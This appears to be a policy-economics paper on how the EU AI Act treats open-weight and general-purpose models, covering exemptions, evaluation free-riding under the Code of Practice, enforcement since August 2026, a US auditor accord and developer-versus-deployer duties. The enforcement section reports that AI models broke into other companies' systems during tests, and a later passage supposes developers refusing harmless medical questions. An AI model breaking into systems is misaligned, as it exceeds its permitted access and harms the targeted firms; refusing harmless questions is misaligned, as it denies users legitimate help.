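The developer of an open-source model does not have to write technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for downstream firms or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer has to publish the model's weights and describe its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A ban on commercial use or an extra charge for companies with many users would disqualify the model. The developer may sell optional services, so Alibaba could probably keep the exemption for a Qwen model while selling hosting for it.

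The licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate. BLOOM's ban on giving medical advice might be too broad to be proportionate. A consortium that relies on its licence instead of safety training could therefore lose the exemption.

The European Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes its weights and describes its model has already achieved much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide.

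Neither reason applies to the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights neither tests whether the model can help someone make a weapon nor prevents it from doing so. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the developer can't recall the copies. The Commission counts a developer's safeguards towards meeting the duties but doesn't accept them as grounds for avoiding or removing the systemic-risk label.

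The exemption is probably too small to change how open the largest developers are. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a developer opens its AI model if the penalty for staying closed is high enough. Under the Act, a developer below the systemic-risk threshold saves only some paperwork and the cost of a representative by opening its model, and a developer above the threshold saves nothing.

### What a downstream firm learns and what it must test

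The Act entitles a firm that builds on a closed model to information about the model's capabilities and limits, which the firm needs to build the model into its product and meet its own duties. If the developer breaks the rules, the firm can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models.

If the hospital downloads an open-source model without systemic risk, it is entitled only to the public description of the model's capabilities and limits, and instructions for using it. The developer does not have to share detailed test results and may not have run any safety tests.

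The firm remains responsible for its finished product, which the Act calls an AI system. The developer's tests don't cover the bank's instructions to its chatbot, the filters around it or the documents it can read, so the bank has good reason to test all of these together. The law's strictest requirements for finished products apply only to high-risk uses, and the 2026 amendment postponed them. Mayer Brown gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses in education, employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

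Whether a product counts as high-risk depends partly on how its seller describes it. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a product sold for general use counts as high-risk unless its seller excludes the high-risk uses. The seller of a homework tutor could therefore avoid some duties by stating clearly that schools must not use it to grade pupils.

The amendment also bans the sale of AI systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent users from making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Downstream firms have little commercial reason to pay for these measures. Sellers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers AI systems, so when a developer only publishes weights, the duty may fall on the firm that turns them into a product.

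### Relying on work already done on another model

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They recognise that evaluation takes "significant investment of time and resources" and encourage providers to share methods and infrastructure.

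The code also lets a provider do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The provider compares the two models separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The new model must not raise materially different dangers, score higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities, or differ in any known way that would materially increase the risk.

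If the new model meets these conditions, its provider does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. The provider may also be exempt from publishing a summary of its safety report and from updating the report every six months. It must still identify the model's risks, run its own evaluations and add any safeguards the model needs.

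This can avoid a lot of duplicate testing. Suppose five developers have similar models, an outside evaluation costs 100, and comparing a new model with a reference model costs 10. If each developer commissions its own evaluation, the five spend 500 in total. If four of them rely on the first developer's evaluation and pay only for the comparison, the total is 140.

The same provision allows free-riding. The first developer pays 100 and the other four pay 10 each, although an equal split would be 28 each. The code does not require the other four to reimburse the first. As in Varian's model, each developer may then prefer to wait for another to go first.

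A provider can do this only if it knows enough about the reference model to make the comparison. Under the code, a provider is presumed to know enough if it built the model itself, or if it has the weights and everything else it would need for a full risk assessment. The developer of a closed model can keep this information private or charge for it, which makes its evaluation a club good. The developer of a well-documented open-weight model can't charge, so its evaluation is the easiest to free-ride on.

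The new model also can't be materially more dangerous than the reference model. The developer of the most capable model will therefore usually have to pay for its own outside evaluation, while developers of less capable models can save money. The leading developer is in a similar position to Olson's large member.

A mistake in the first evaluation could also affect every model that relies on it. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the other providers have six months to find a new one or complete the work they skipped. A reference model may not have had a full assessment, because any model on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can qualify if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

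Under the code, a provider doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little. When Moonshot releases a strong open-weight model, it may therefore reduce its competitors' security costs.

Smaller providers can ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations, so taxpayers may cover some of the cost. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a safety framework that includes a section on similarly safe models and that anyone can copy.

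### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month it confirmed that it had asked providers for information about systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that it asked more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

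The requests followed incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests. In September a Commission spokesperson said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

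Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and some of the models involved were still in testing. The Commission could reply that the guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and that providers of models with systemic risk must manage those risks throughout that life. This argument is stronger for a model that the company later releases than for one it never meant to sell.

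No enforcement step reported by early December was specifically about an open-weight or jointly built model. The Commission has not published the full list of companies that received its requests, so developers of such models may be on it. Developers that released their models before August 2025, as DeepSeek did with R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

A recall would also achieve less for an open-weight model. The Commission could make a provider take the weights off a public repository, but the hospital and a fraudster would both keep their copies. Enforcement for these models has to come before release to be fully effective.

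### The American auditors

The United States has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Missing the auditor deadline carries no penalty (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

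Each company is to hire its own auditor, so presumably it will also pay the fee. The cost would then fall on the company that provides the model, and one audit can cover a model that thousands of firms use. But an auditor that wants the company to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. To address this, the European code requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the provider. The provider must still give them access to the model, enough time and other resources.

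It is unclear who will be able to use the American auditors' findings. If only the company sees them, the bank will know an audit took place but not whether the model passed. If the company shares them with its customers, the findings become a club good, and the bank can use them to decide what else to test. Publishing them would also help competitors and firms that use open-weight models. But detailed findings could show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards, so the auditors might have to publish a summary and give the rest only to developers and regulators.

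Under the European code, providers must include any available reports by outside evaluators in their submissions to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings. When researchers get access to a model after its release, the provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The accord covers NVIDIA, so its auditor might examine models from the Nemotron Coalition. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not signatories. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

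### Should duties fall on developers or deployers?

The European Commission argues that providers of general-purpose models have a "particular role and responsibility" because so many products depend on their models and downstream firms need to understand them. A developer can also improve safety once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to pay for the same work. Some protections are possible only for the developer. The bank can't remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, for example, and the school may not have anyone who can test a model. Laufer and colleagues add another reason to place duties on the developer, since in their theoretical model a weak requirement on the adapter alone can make the product less safe.

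During negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy countered in a joint paper, reported by Reuters in November 2023, that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology itself. The Apertus team likewise left protection against jailbreaks to deployers, and NVIDIA advises firms to evaluate and control the whole system in which they use an open model.

Deployers know things that a developer cannot. A hospital, for example, knows which drug doses would be dangerous for its patients, while the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. A developer made responsible for every possible use might refuse harmless medical questions or stop releasing open models. Small developers and public projects would find it hardest to pay for these duties.

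Under Varian's rule for total-effort cases, the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost is responsible for it. The developer is usually the right party to prevent help with biological weapons, because anyone can misuse an unprotected model and the hospital can do nothing about other copies. The hospital or the firm that built its medical chatbot is usually the right party to prevent wrong drug doses. The Act roughly follows this division by giving developers duties for systemic risks and giving sellers and users of AI systems duties for high-risk uses.

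Ordinary harmful answers can fall outside the Act's duties for both systemic-risk models and high-risk systems. Suppose a company builds a homework tutor on an open-source model without systemic risk, and a pupil gets it to encourage self-harm. The Act did not require the developer to train the model to refuse. If the tutor is not a high-risk system, the Act does not require the company to test for this failure either, even after December 2027. Consumer law or concern for its reputation may still give the company a reason to test, but the company and the developer can each leave the work to the other.
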